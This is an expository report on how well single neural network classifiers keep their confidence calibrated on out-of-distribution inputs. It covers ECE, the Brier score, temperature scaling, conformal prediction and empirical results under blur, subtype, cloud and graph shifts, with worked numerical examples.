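# How reliable a single neural network is on out-of-distribution inputs, and why this is harder than in-distribution calibration

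## What does calibration promise, and why can it be kept on familiar data?

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs can answer only "cat" or "dog", even when shown an aeroplane. It also gives a probability, which most users read as the chance that the answer is right. Engineers can make this probability accurate for new photographs of cats and dogs with very little work, but it can be completely wrong for the aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They note that the classifier may mislabel the aeroplane with high confidence if the picture contains the features that separate cats from dogs, although it looks like neither animal.

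The probability matters when a person or another program acts on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. A self-driving car should rely on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network gives a low probability, and a diagnosis network should pass low-probability cases to a doctor. Both depend on the network giving low probabilities when it is likely to be wrong.

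### From logits to confidence

A network works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers in the last hidden layer are the features. From the features the output layer computes one raw score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and rabbit, and a photograph gives the logits 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the answer is "cat" with a confidence of 54.6/58.3, or 0.94.

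This formula readily produces high confidence because the exponential grows so fast. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point out that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially, and that networks rarely split the probability evenly between classes, even for inputs unlike the training data. The formula also has no output for "none of these". If the cat-and-dog network gave the aeroplane 0.5 and 0.5, a user would still think the picture showed a cat or a dog.

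### Unfamiliar inputs, and what one might ask of a network

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from another. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) formalizes the task of detecting OOD images. A network is trained on images from a distribution P, test images come from a mixture of P and another distribution Q, and the task is to decide whether each test image came from P.

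Inputs can be unfamiliar because of covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the kind or frequency of inputs changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. Li and colleagues list added noise, typed characters in place of handwritten ones, and cartoons in place of photographs. The network can still classify a cartoon cat correctly, because "cat" is still the right label. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes that were not in the training data, so none of the network's labels is correct. The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift, and it is far-OOD because it plainly resembles neither training class. A wolf would be near-OOD, though no formula sets the boundary between the two.

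Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, as with a photograph too dark to tell whether it shows a cat or a small dog. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain that epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and that collecting more data can reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model that learns a sine curve from points between −π and π. The model has no training data outside that range, so a good estimate of its uncertainty grows there.

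A softmax output combines both kinds of uncertainty into one number, so a confidence of 0.6 may reflect either an ambiguous photograph or a breed missing from the training set. This hardly matters on familiar data, because labelled examples kept out of training show how often answers at 0.6 are wrong, whatever the reason.

People who want a network to be "reliable" on unfamiliar inputs may mean any of three things. They may want its confidence to match its accuracy under shift, so that if accuracy falls from 95% on photographs to 70% on cartoons, confidence also falls to 70%. They may want the network, or a rule attached to it, to flag unfamiliar inputs. Or, most ambitiously, they may want the network to answer correctly anyway.

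A method can meet one of these demands and fail another. A network that labels cartoon cats correctly doesn't need to flag them, so a rule that flags every cartoon discards correct answers even though it scores well as a detector. On the aeroplane, the network can't give a correct answer. Its confidence can't match its accuracy either, because its accuracy there is zero and the larger of two probabilities that sum to one is always at least 0.5. It can only flag the image. Hendrycks and Gimpel found a case in which flagging worked fairly well although confidence was badly off. They fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, though the images contained no digits. Its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

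This report is about a single network, meaning one trained set of weights. That includes Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same weights several times per input, with a random part of the units switched off each time, and averages the outputs. Deep ensembles are excluded because they average the predictions of several networks, each trained separately from a different random start. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks, which requires ten times the training and ten sets of weights to store and run. This extra computation and storage is the main reason for asking how much one network can do.

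### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that of a hundred answers at 80% confidence about eighty are right. With Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The outer probability is taken over a distribution of inputs, so a network can only be calibrated for a particular distribution and may be far off on another. The idea of calibration is older than neural networks. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, trace it to meteorologists who wanted to assess rain forecasts.

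Hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by their size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th bin, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in it, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and another holds the other 400, with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 68%. The ECE is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8 percentage points. Guo and colleagues used fifteen equal-width bins, as do many later papers.

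Binning can hide calibration errors. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give an extreme example in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 exactly when x lies in the middle half of that range. A predictor's estimated probability that the label is 1 rises with x from just below 0.5 to just above it. Each output then corresponds to a single x, whose label is certain, so the calibration error without bins is 0.5. With two bins split at 0.5, the label averages 0.5 in each, and the binned error is close to zero. A low ECE on a benchmark therefore means that confidence is about right on average within each bin, but errors may still cancel inside a bin.

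A more basic weakness of calibration is that even a useless predictor can have it. Suppose 60% of the photographs show dogs, and a program outputs "dog, 0.6" regardless of the image. It is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence, so its ECE is zero. More generally, Gupta and colleagues prove that a two-class predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if its output equals the average label among all inputs that share some summary. The summary may contain the whole input, which gives the best possible predictor, nothing at all, which gives the constant 0.6, or any amount of information in between.

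For this reason researchers report a proper scoring rule alongside ECE. Such a score is best, on average, when the predictor outputs the true probabilities, so nobody can improve it by retreating to class frequencies. The Brier score is the usual choice. For one input with K classes it is

BS = (1/K) Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Averaged over a test set, lower is better. The following figures apply both measures to the two-class example.

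| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog, 0.60" for every photograph | 60% | 0% | 0.2400 |
| Confidence always 0.95 | 95% | 0% | 0.0475 |
| Confidence always 0.99 | 95% | 4% | 0.0491 |

ECE does not distinguish the constant answer from the useful network with confidence 0.95, but their Brier scores are far apart. However, the overconfidence in the last row barely changes the Brier score. Both results follow from a decomposition that Ovadia and colleagues set out, in which the Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty is the spread of the labels, here 0.24. Resolution measures how far the predictions usefully depart from the overall class frequencies, and it is zero for the constant answer. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a gap of 0.04 adds only 0.0016. Reporting only one of the two scores can therefore give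 readers quite a wrong idea of a network.

Both measures need a true label from the list, which the aeroplane lacks, so flagging needs a separate measure. A detector is a rule that computes a familiarity score for each input and flags the input as OOD if the score falls below a threshold. The simplest score is the confidence itself, the baseline Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Raising the threshold misses fewer OOD inputs but causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random familiar input higher than a random OOD one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 90% in the digit example was an AUROC.

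The other common measure, FPR@95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. If the detector accepts 40 of 100 aeroplanes at that threshold, its FPR@95 is 40%.

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of the detector's flags that are false alarms does. If one input in a hundred is an aeroplane and the FPR@95 is 40%, the detector flags 60 of the 100 aeroplanes among 10,000 inputs. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary photographs, so 495 of its 555 flags are false alarms.

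### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for miscalibrated confidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the accurate networks of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network (ResNet) was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

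Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can only lower this sum further by becoming more confident. In one of their runs, the error on test data fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on test data got worse, so the network's probabilities were getting worse even as it chose the correct class more often. They do not claim to have proved the cause, but the mechanism fits their measurements.

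Temperature scaling leaves the trained network alone and changes only the last step. An engineer runs the frozen network on a held-out labelled set, stores the logits, and looks for a single positive number T, the temperature, by which to divide them all. The best T is the one that minimises the negative log-likelihood on the held-out set, which *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) writes, up to notation, as

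L(T) = −Σᵢ log softmax(zᵢ / T)[yᵢ]

where zᵢ holds the logits of the i-th held-out example and the bracket picks out the probability of its true class yᵢ. From then on the system divides the logits of every new input by the same T before it applies the softmax. Since the search involves one unknown, it takes a fraction of a second.

The earlier logits of 4, 1 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.94. At temperature 2 they become 2, 0.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, so the top probability falls to 7.39/10.04, or 0.74. The answer is still "cat", because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in order, so temperature scaling never changes the network's accuracy. As T grows, the three probabilities approach one third each, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top one approaches 1.

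A simple hypothetical case shows how a temperature of 2 might arise. 500 held-out photographs all produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 in some order, and the top class is right for 368 of them, the middle class for 82 and the bottom class for 50. The network is 94% confident but only 73.6% accurate. Fitting the temperature gives T = 2, because the softmax probabilities are then 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100, which match the observed shares.

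Real logits vary from photograph to photograph, so a single T cannot match every share at once. Setting the derivative of L to zero shows that the true class's logit, averaged over the held-out set, must equal the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities. In an overconfident network the first average is lower than the second, and the fit raises T until they are equal.

Temperature scaling can remove much of the expected calibration error (ECE) by fitting a single parameter. In the tests of Guo and colleagues, most networks started with an ECE between 4% and 10%. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, and from 5.48% to 1.86% for a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear map of the logits, raised the 110-layer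 network's ECE to 25.49% because it has thousands of parameters on CIFAR-100 and overfitted the 5,000 held-out images.

Recent measurements mostly agree. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 4.16% before temperature scaling and 1.14% after it for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. The network is right about 95.3% of the time, so if the gap is all overconfidence, its average confidence before scaling was above 99%, and it was nearly certain about almost every image, including those it misclassified.

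In the same work, however, temperature scaling raised the ECE of a 121-layer network from 8.26% to 15.01% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The fit minimises the negative log-likelihood, which does not guarantee a lower ECE, so anyone who uses the method should measure the result on fresh labelled data.

Networks are not always overconfident before scaling. Zhang and colleagues took three transformers, a newer type of network, that had already been trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10. The networks' ECE was between 0.75% and 1.12% without correction. However, all three had accuracy near 98%, which leaves less room for error of any kind, so this is not evidence that transformers are calibrated in general.

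Temperature scaling does little to help flag out-of-distribution inputs, and with two classes it provably doesn't help at all. In the cat-and-dog network, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing every gap by the same positive number doesn't change how the photographs rank by confidence, so an aeroplane that outranked most of the dogs before scaling still does, and the AUROC of a detector based on confidence stays the same.

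### Why it works on familiar data

The condition Guo and colleagues assume is that the training, validation and test data share a distribution. Statisticians usually work with a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability. A sequence of examples is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this informally as the sequence being equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution and draws without replacement from a finite pool are both exchangeable.

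If held-out and future photographs are exchangeable, any future photograph could just as well have landed in the held-out set. The gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy is therefore the same on both, up to chance. The engineer can measure that gap by counting how often the network is right at each confidence level on the labelled held-out photographs, without knowing why the network is overconfident or having access to its inner workings.

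Training data can't be used to check calibration, even though they come from the same source, because training has already fitted the network's weights to them. A large network can classify nearly all of its training examples correctly, so 99% confidence looks justified on those examples even if the network is less accurate on new ones.

If n independent predictions have a true accuracy of a, the observed accuracy has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/n). For a group of 500 predictions at 90% accuracy, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so overconfidence of 5 points in that group would be clearly detectable. With 50 predictions the standard error is 4.2 points, and the same gap could be due to chance. With 5,000 it is 0.4 points. On familiar data, calibration can therefore be measured more precisely by labelling more examples.

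Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that one can use held-out data to certify that a fixed network has a low binned ECE, whatever the data distribution. With 95% probability, the true binned ECE exceeds the measured one by at most √(2 ln(20)/n), which is 3.5 percentage points for 5,000 examples and 1.5 for 25,000. But no such certificate exists for the ECE without bins when the network's outputs vary continuously.

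Temperature scaling is not guaranteed to be calibrated for every possible distribution, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the same is true of all parametric methods of its kind. Histogram binning, which replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy observed there, does have a guarantee. With fifteen bins and 5,000 examples, its expected ECE is at most 3.9%, according to a bound given by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Yet temperature scaling often does better in practice. In Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, it left an ECE of 1.26%, compared with 2.66% for histogram binning. The worst-case distributions in these theorems seem to be rare among real datasets.

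This argument depends on held-out data being a good substitute for future data. If the held-out photographs come from last year's cameras and the future ones from a new camera model, the count is still accurate for last year's cameras but may not be for the new ones. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on held-out data did not carry over to shifted data.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

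Conformal prediction offers a similar guarantee, but it returns a set of classes instead of one class with a probability. The set contains the true class with a chosen frequency, say 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, for a trained classifier and about 500 held-out examples.

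Each held-out example gets a score equal to one minus the probability that the network gives to the true class, so the score is high when the network is badly wrong. With the n scores sorted from lowest to highest, q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the tolerated error rate. For n = 500 and α = 0.1, q is the 451st smallest score. The prediction for a new input is the set of every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

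If q is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with the probabilities 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 therefore gets the set "cat or dog". A photograph with the probabilities 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 gets only "cat", a smaller set that reflects lower uncertainty.

If the new example is exchangeable with the 500 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the joint ranking, ties aside. The set misses the true class only if the new score is above the 451st-lowest old score, so it includes the true class with probability 451/501, or just over 90%. In general, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Unlike the standard error above, this guarantee is exact for a finite sample, and it holds for any network, however poor. A poor network produces larger sets. If the scores are pure noise, Angelopoulos and Bates note, the sets are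 random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

The 90% is an average over both possible held-out sets and inputs. With one particular held-out set of 500, the coverage a user gets varies around 90%, again with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The averaging over inputs matters more. If four photographs in five are easy and their sets contain the right label 95% of the time, the sets for the hard fifth may contain it only 70% of the time, and overall coverage will still be 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the simple score above tends to give hard groups too little coverage and easy ones too much. Other scores reduce the imbalance, but none can remove it in general. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, recall that an exact guarantee for each individual input is impossible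 without assumptions about the distribution.

Average coverage can therefore fall below its target just because the mix of inputs changes. If hard photographs become half of the total, coverage in the example drops to 82.5%, even though the network's output for each photograph is the same as before. Reweighting the held-out examples can correct this when the new mix is known. It cannot help with the aeroplane, because the true label is missing from every set the method could return.

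## What happens to calibration when the inputs change?

Suppose the cat-and-dog network is right about 90% of new photographs and is 90% confident on average, so it needs no correction. Its owner then installs it behind a camera with a poor lens that blurs every photograph. Average confidence falls to 80%, but accuracy falls further, to 55%, so the network is now overconfident by 25 percentage points.

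A higher temperature would fix this only for the blurred photographs. Suppose all photographs of one kind get the same confidence. With two classes, a confidence of p means that the logits differ by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.386 for 80% and 0.201 for 55%. A temperature of 1.386/0.201, or 6.9, therefore lowers confidence on blurred photographs from 80% to 55%, which matches accuracy. The same temperature lowers confidence on sharp photographs from 90% to 58%, although the network is still right 90% of the time.

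A slight blur needs yet another temperature. If it leaves the network 85% confident and 75% accurate, the right value is 1.6.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.6 | Confidence at T = 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90% | 90% | 80% | 58% |
| Slightly blurred | 75% | 85% | 75% | 56% |
| Badly blurred | 55% | 80% | 70% | 55% |

Each temperature suits one row and fails on the other two. An engineer who fits the temperature using only sharp held-out photographs will get T = 1, which leaves the error on blurred ones unchanged. Choosing a better temperature would require labelled photographs from the new camera, or at least a good estimate of the network's accuracy on them. Picking a high temperature to be safe makes the three confidences nearly the same, as the last column shows, so a user can hardly tell from them which predictions to trust.

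### Eighty distorted test sets

In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues measured the effect by training residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorting the test photographs in 16 ways, each at five strengths. This gave them 80 shifted test sets per dataset, all with known labels. They compared an uncorrected network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. They also tried variants that treat only the last layer this way and so need less computation. Deep ensembles did best overall.

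The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over the 80 test sets. On a quarter of them, the ECE was at least as high as the figure in the last column.

| Dataset and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no correction | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| ImageNet, no correction | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
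| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| ImageNet, dropout | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |

Temperature scaling reduced calibration error at every quartile, presumably because the networks were already overconfident on clean photographs. The temperature that suits clean photographs also lowers confidence on distorted ones, but not by enough. On CIFAR-10, scaling removed about three fifths of the error at the lower quartile and less than two fifths at the upper one.

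Dropout did somewhat better on ECE, but its median Brier score on ImageNet was slightly worse than that of temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 runs per image for these figures, though they saw diminishing returns beyond about five. Using dropout only in the last layer did not help on CIFAR-10, where the upper-quartile ECE was 29.2%. Variational inference did well on small image datasets, but the team found it hard to get working on ImageNet.

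In the text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network to sort posts from ten internet newsgroups, then gave it posts from ten others. ECE does not apply to this kind of semantic shift, so they checked whether the network spread its probabilities more evenly over the classes. Temperature scaling made little difference to this spread.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse on advertising data. The task was to predict clicks from 37 million records, and Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing category values with random ones. The upper-quartile ECE rose from 13.5% without temperature scaling to 14.9% with it, and the other quartiles rose too. A fitted temperature below 1 raises confidence on every input, so it would worsen calibration in a network that shift makes overconfident.

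Calibration can also worsen without artificial distortions. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, a 2026 paper on covariate shift, networks trained on postal digits and house numbers had an ECE of 1.54% on new examples from those sources and 16.2% on a third collection, of handwritten digits.

### Newer models, and errors that cancel

Some newer networks are underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older designs (a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer). On clean ImageNet photographs, the recent models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, while the Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the Vision Transformer's to 2.1%.

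Hekler and colleagues then distorted the photographs in 19 ways at five strengths. All the models became less accurate as the distortion grew. The older models' ECE rose, as in 2019, but the recent models' ECE fell.

The older and recent models differed in a similar way on two sets of undistorted photographs. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs, collected by the procedure used for the original dataset. The recent models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on this set, while the older models' rose by 1.6 to 5.1. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs that its makers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Calibration there got much worse for the older models and stayed about the same for the recent ones, improving slightly for ConvNeXt. One of the older models was a ResNet-50, so its poor result is partly due to how the photographs were chosen.

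Recent models can appear to adjust their confidence correctly when the inputs change because two errors offset each other. Suppose a network is 80% confident and 89% accurate on clean photographs, so it is underconfident by 9 points. On distorted photographs, its confidence falls by 8 points to 72%, while its accuracy falls by 19 points to 70%. The shift moves the network 11 points towards overconfidence, but the initial underconfidence offsets 9 of those points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to 2.

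Correcting the network's confidence on clean photographs reveals the hidden error on distorted ones. With two classes and the simplification used earlier, a temperature of 0.66 raises confidence on clean photographs to the correct 89%. It also raises confidence on distorted photographs from 72% to 81%, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy there from 2 points to 11.

Hekler and colleagues saw this pattern in EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth level of distortion and by 3.4 points at the fifth, and the more flexible corrections they tried also worsened its calibration at those levels. Correction raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt still benefited from correction on ImageNet-V2 but was better calibrated without correction on ImageNet-A. Hekler and colleagues attribute the falling ECE to shift partly compensating for the initial underconfidence.

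Cancellation is probably only part of the explanation, because the recent models also moved less towards overconfidence than the older ones did. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift, and after correction the recent models still had a lower ECE than the older ones. Their confidence may follow their accuracy more closely, or their accuracy may fall less, so their confidence doesn't have to fall as far to match it. ECE alone can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing the fall in a network's confidence with the fall in its accuracy would show whether the network responds to a shift.

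The advantage also depends on the data. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and the ResNet, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. When they distorted the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the favourable results on ImageNet come from training on huge collections of similar photographs rather than from the architecture. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model's calibration on ImageNet will carry over to its scans.

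### When confidence hardly moves

Blur makes a network less confident. New varieties of a familiar class reduce its confidence less, as Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) show in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", and tested them on subtypes missing from the training set. The label "dog" is still correct for a new breed, so the network could in principle get every photograph right.

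On a version of ImageNet with 25 broad categories, a 50-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar subtypes to 60.7% on new ones. Its confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, so its ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%. Both drops were smaller on a plant and animal dataset with thousands of species in training, where accuracy fell by 12.6 points and confidence by 3.6.

Su and colleagues also distorted photographs of the familiar subtypes until accuracy fell as far as it had on the new ones, to test whether confidence would fall equally. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the distorted photographs and 9.9 points on the new subtypes. A network's confidence therefore responds more to a poor image than to an unfamiliar subtype, such as a new kind of dog. These networks were trained from scratch; pretraining on ImageNet reduced the overconfidence but did not remove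 it.

Temperature scaling on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and temperature scaling does little to fix this. On three of the datasets, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one fell by 0.15 to 0.18.

Satellite images provide a harsher test. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple output layer on each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into features. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. On clean images the two trained groups were almost equal, with accuracy near 84% and an ECE below 4%.

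Lehmann and colleagues then added artificial clouds. At the third of five levels, average accuracy over all the encoders fell to 34%. Temperature scaling slightly raised the ECE, from 40.0% to 40.3% for the satellite-trained group and from 24.1% to 25.1% for the group trained on ordinary photographs. They had fitted the temperatures on 400 clean images, where the networks were already close to calibrated, so there was little to correct. At the highest level, clouds cover the whole image and no network could be expected to name what lies beneath, but a reliable one would become much less confident.

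Calibration on clean images was also a poor guide to which encoder would be well calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between ECE on clean images and ECE at the third cloud level was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest that satellite-trained encoders may be more overconfident because their features are too rigid. Distortion changed the overall arrangement of these features less than it did in the other encoders, but destroyed just as much of the information needed for the task. If the features hardly change, the logits hardly change either, and confidence stays high. The evidence consists of correlations across encoders, and Panopticon, a satellite-trained encoder with rigid features, was the least overconfident of all. The satellite-trained and photograph-trained encoders also differed in architecture, size and training recipe.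 Training on ordinary photographs often includes blurred and recoloured images, which might explain part of the difference in overconfidence.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that averages over many functions consistent with the training data. Replacing the output layer with one roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 3.6% to 10.8%. Choosing a high temperature for the cat-and-dog network involves the same trade-off.

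### A mechanism from graph networks

Graph neural networks classify linked items, such as members of a social network, by combining each item's features with those of its neighbours. In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) works out how distribution shift affects the calibration of a simple graph neural network with two equally common classes.

Let t be the difference between the two logits. In Bahi's model, t follows a bell curve with mean m for one class and −m for the other, and both curves have variance s². When the network chooses the first class at some positive t, the chance that it is right depends on the relative heights of the two curves at that point. Dividing one height by the other gives exp(2mt/s²), so with σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)),

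accuracy at t = σ(κt), where κ = 2m/s², and confidence at t = σ(t).

The network is calibrated when κ = 1, overconfident when κ is below 1 and underconfident when κ is above 1. A temperature of 1/κ makes confidence equal accuracy at every t. For the badly blurred photographs, κ would be 0.145 and the temperature 6.9.

Noise in the features increases s² but leaves m alone. It therefore always lowers κ and makes a calibrated network overconfident. Changes in the links can push it either way. If h is the share of links that join items of the same class, and ρ is the strength of the class signal relative to the noise, then moving from an old graph with share h₀ to a new one with share h₁ gives

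κ = [(2h₁ − 1)(1 + 4h₀(1 − h₀)ρ)] / [(2h₀ − 1)(1 + 4h₁(1 − h₁)ρ)].

Suppose a network is calibrated at h₀ = 0.8 with ρ = 1. If the share drops to 0.6, κ is 0.28 and the right temperature is 3.6. If it rises to 0.9, the neighbours become more informative, κ is 1.61 and the right temperature is 0.62. Which change will occur can't be predicted from the old graph's data. In Bahi's simulations, the predicted temperatures correlated with the best ones at 0.99.

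Bahi also added noise to the features of five real graphs and measured the ECE with four choices of temperature. The last column uses labels from the shifted graph, which a deployed system would not have.

| Graph | No correction | Fitted on original data | Estimated without labels | Fitted on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 14.5% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
| amazon-ratings | 8.5% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 2.4% |
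| tolokers | 13.2% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| minesweeper | 12.3% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| questions | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

A single well-chosen temperature was enough to calibrate the network on each shifted graph, but finding that temperature without labels is hard. Bahi's label-free method estimates accuracy from the network's confidence and from how often its answers change under small disturbances, then sets the temperature so that average confidence matches the estimate. On amazon-ratings, it estimated accuracy at 81% when the true figure was 38%, and the resulting temperature made calibration five times worse.

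The proof covers a linear network with normally distributed features and many neighbours per item, and Bahi expects it to hold only qualitatively for deeper networks. But the central step uses only the distance between the classes and the spread of the logits, and neither is specific to graphs. Something similar may well happen in image classifiers. Noise would widen the spread, and an unfamiliar breed of dog would lie closer to the boundary with cats.

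### Calibrating for shifts nobody has sampled

Some methods learn a correction from several known kinds of data, or from held-out data altered to resemble the expected shift. These methods are of limited use when nobody knows what the shift will be. Other methods change the training so that the network's confidence stays better calibrated in general, without using any data from the new setting.

Zhang and colleagues propose a training method of this sort, called Frequency-aware Gradient Rectification (FGR). It rests on the idea that networks rely too much on fine texture, which shift easily disturbs. During the later part of training, FGR removes fine detail from some of the images with a filter like the one in JPEG compression. Filtering alone tends to make the network underconfident on ordinary images, so FGR adds a safeguard. At each step it computes the gradient g of the main training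 objective and the gradient c of a smooth version of the ECE on unfiltered images. If the two conflict, meaning that g·c is negative, it replaces g with

g − (g·c / ‖c‖²) c,

which removes the part of the update that would worsen calibration on familiar data.

On distorted CIFAR-10 photographs, a 121-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 23.5% after standard training and 9.0% with FGR, at about the same accuracy. Temperature scaling lowered the standard network's ECE to 17.2% and raised the FGR network's to 9.9%, so the FGR network was still better calibrated.

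Several rival methods fail that comparison. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, had an ECE of 14.8% on the same photographs, apparently much better than standard training's, but after temperature scaling it was 17.8%, slightly worse than the standard network's. Label smoothing, which trains towards less extreme probabilities, rose from 16.4% to 18.4%. This is probably the cancellation described above, since these methods make a network less confident everywhere and correction on clean data removes that advantage. In a separate test, FGR had an ECE of 0.65% on clean CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on the distorted version, so initial underconfidence can't explain its result.

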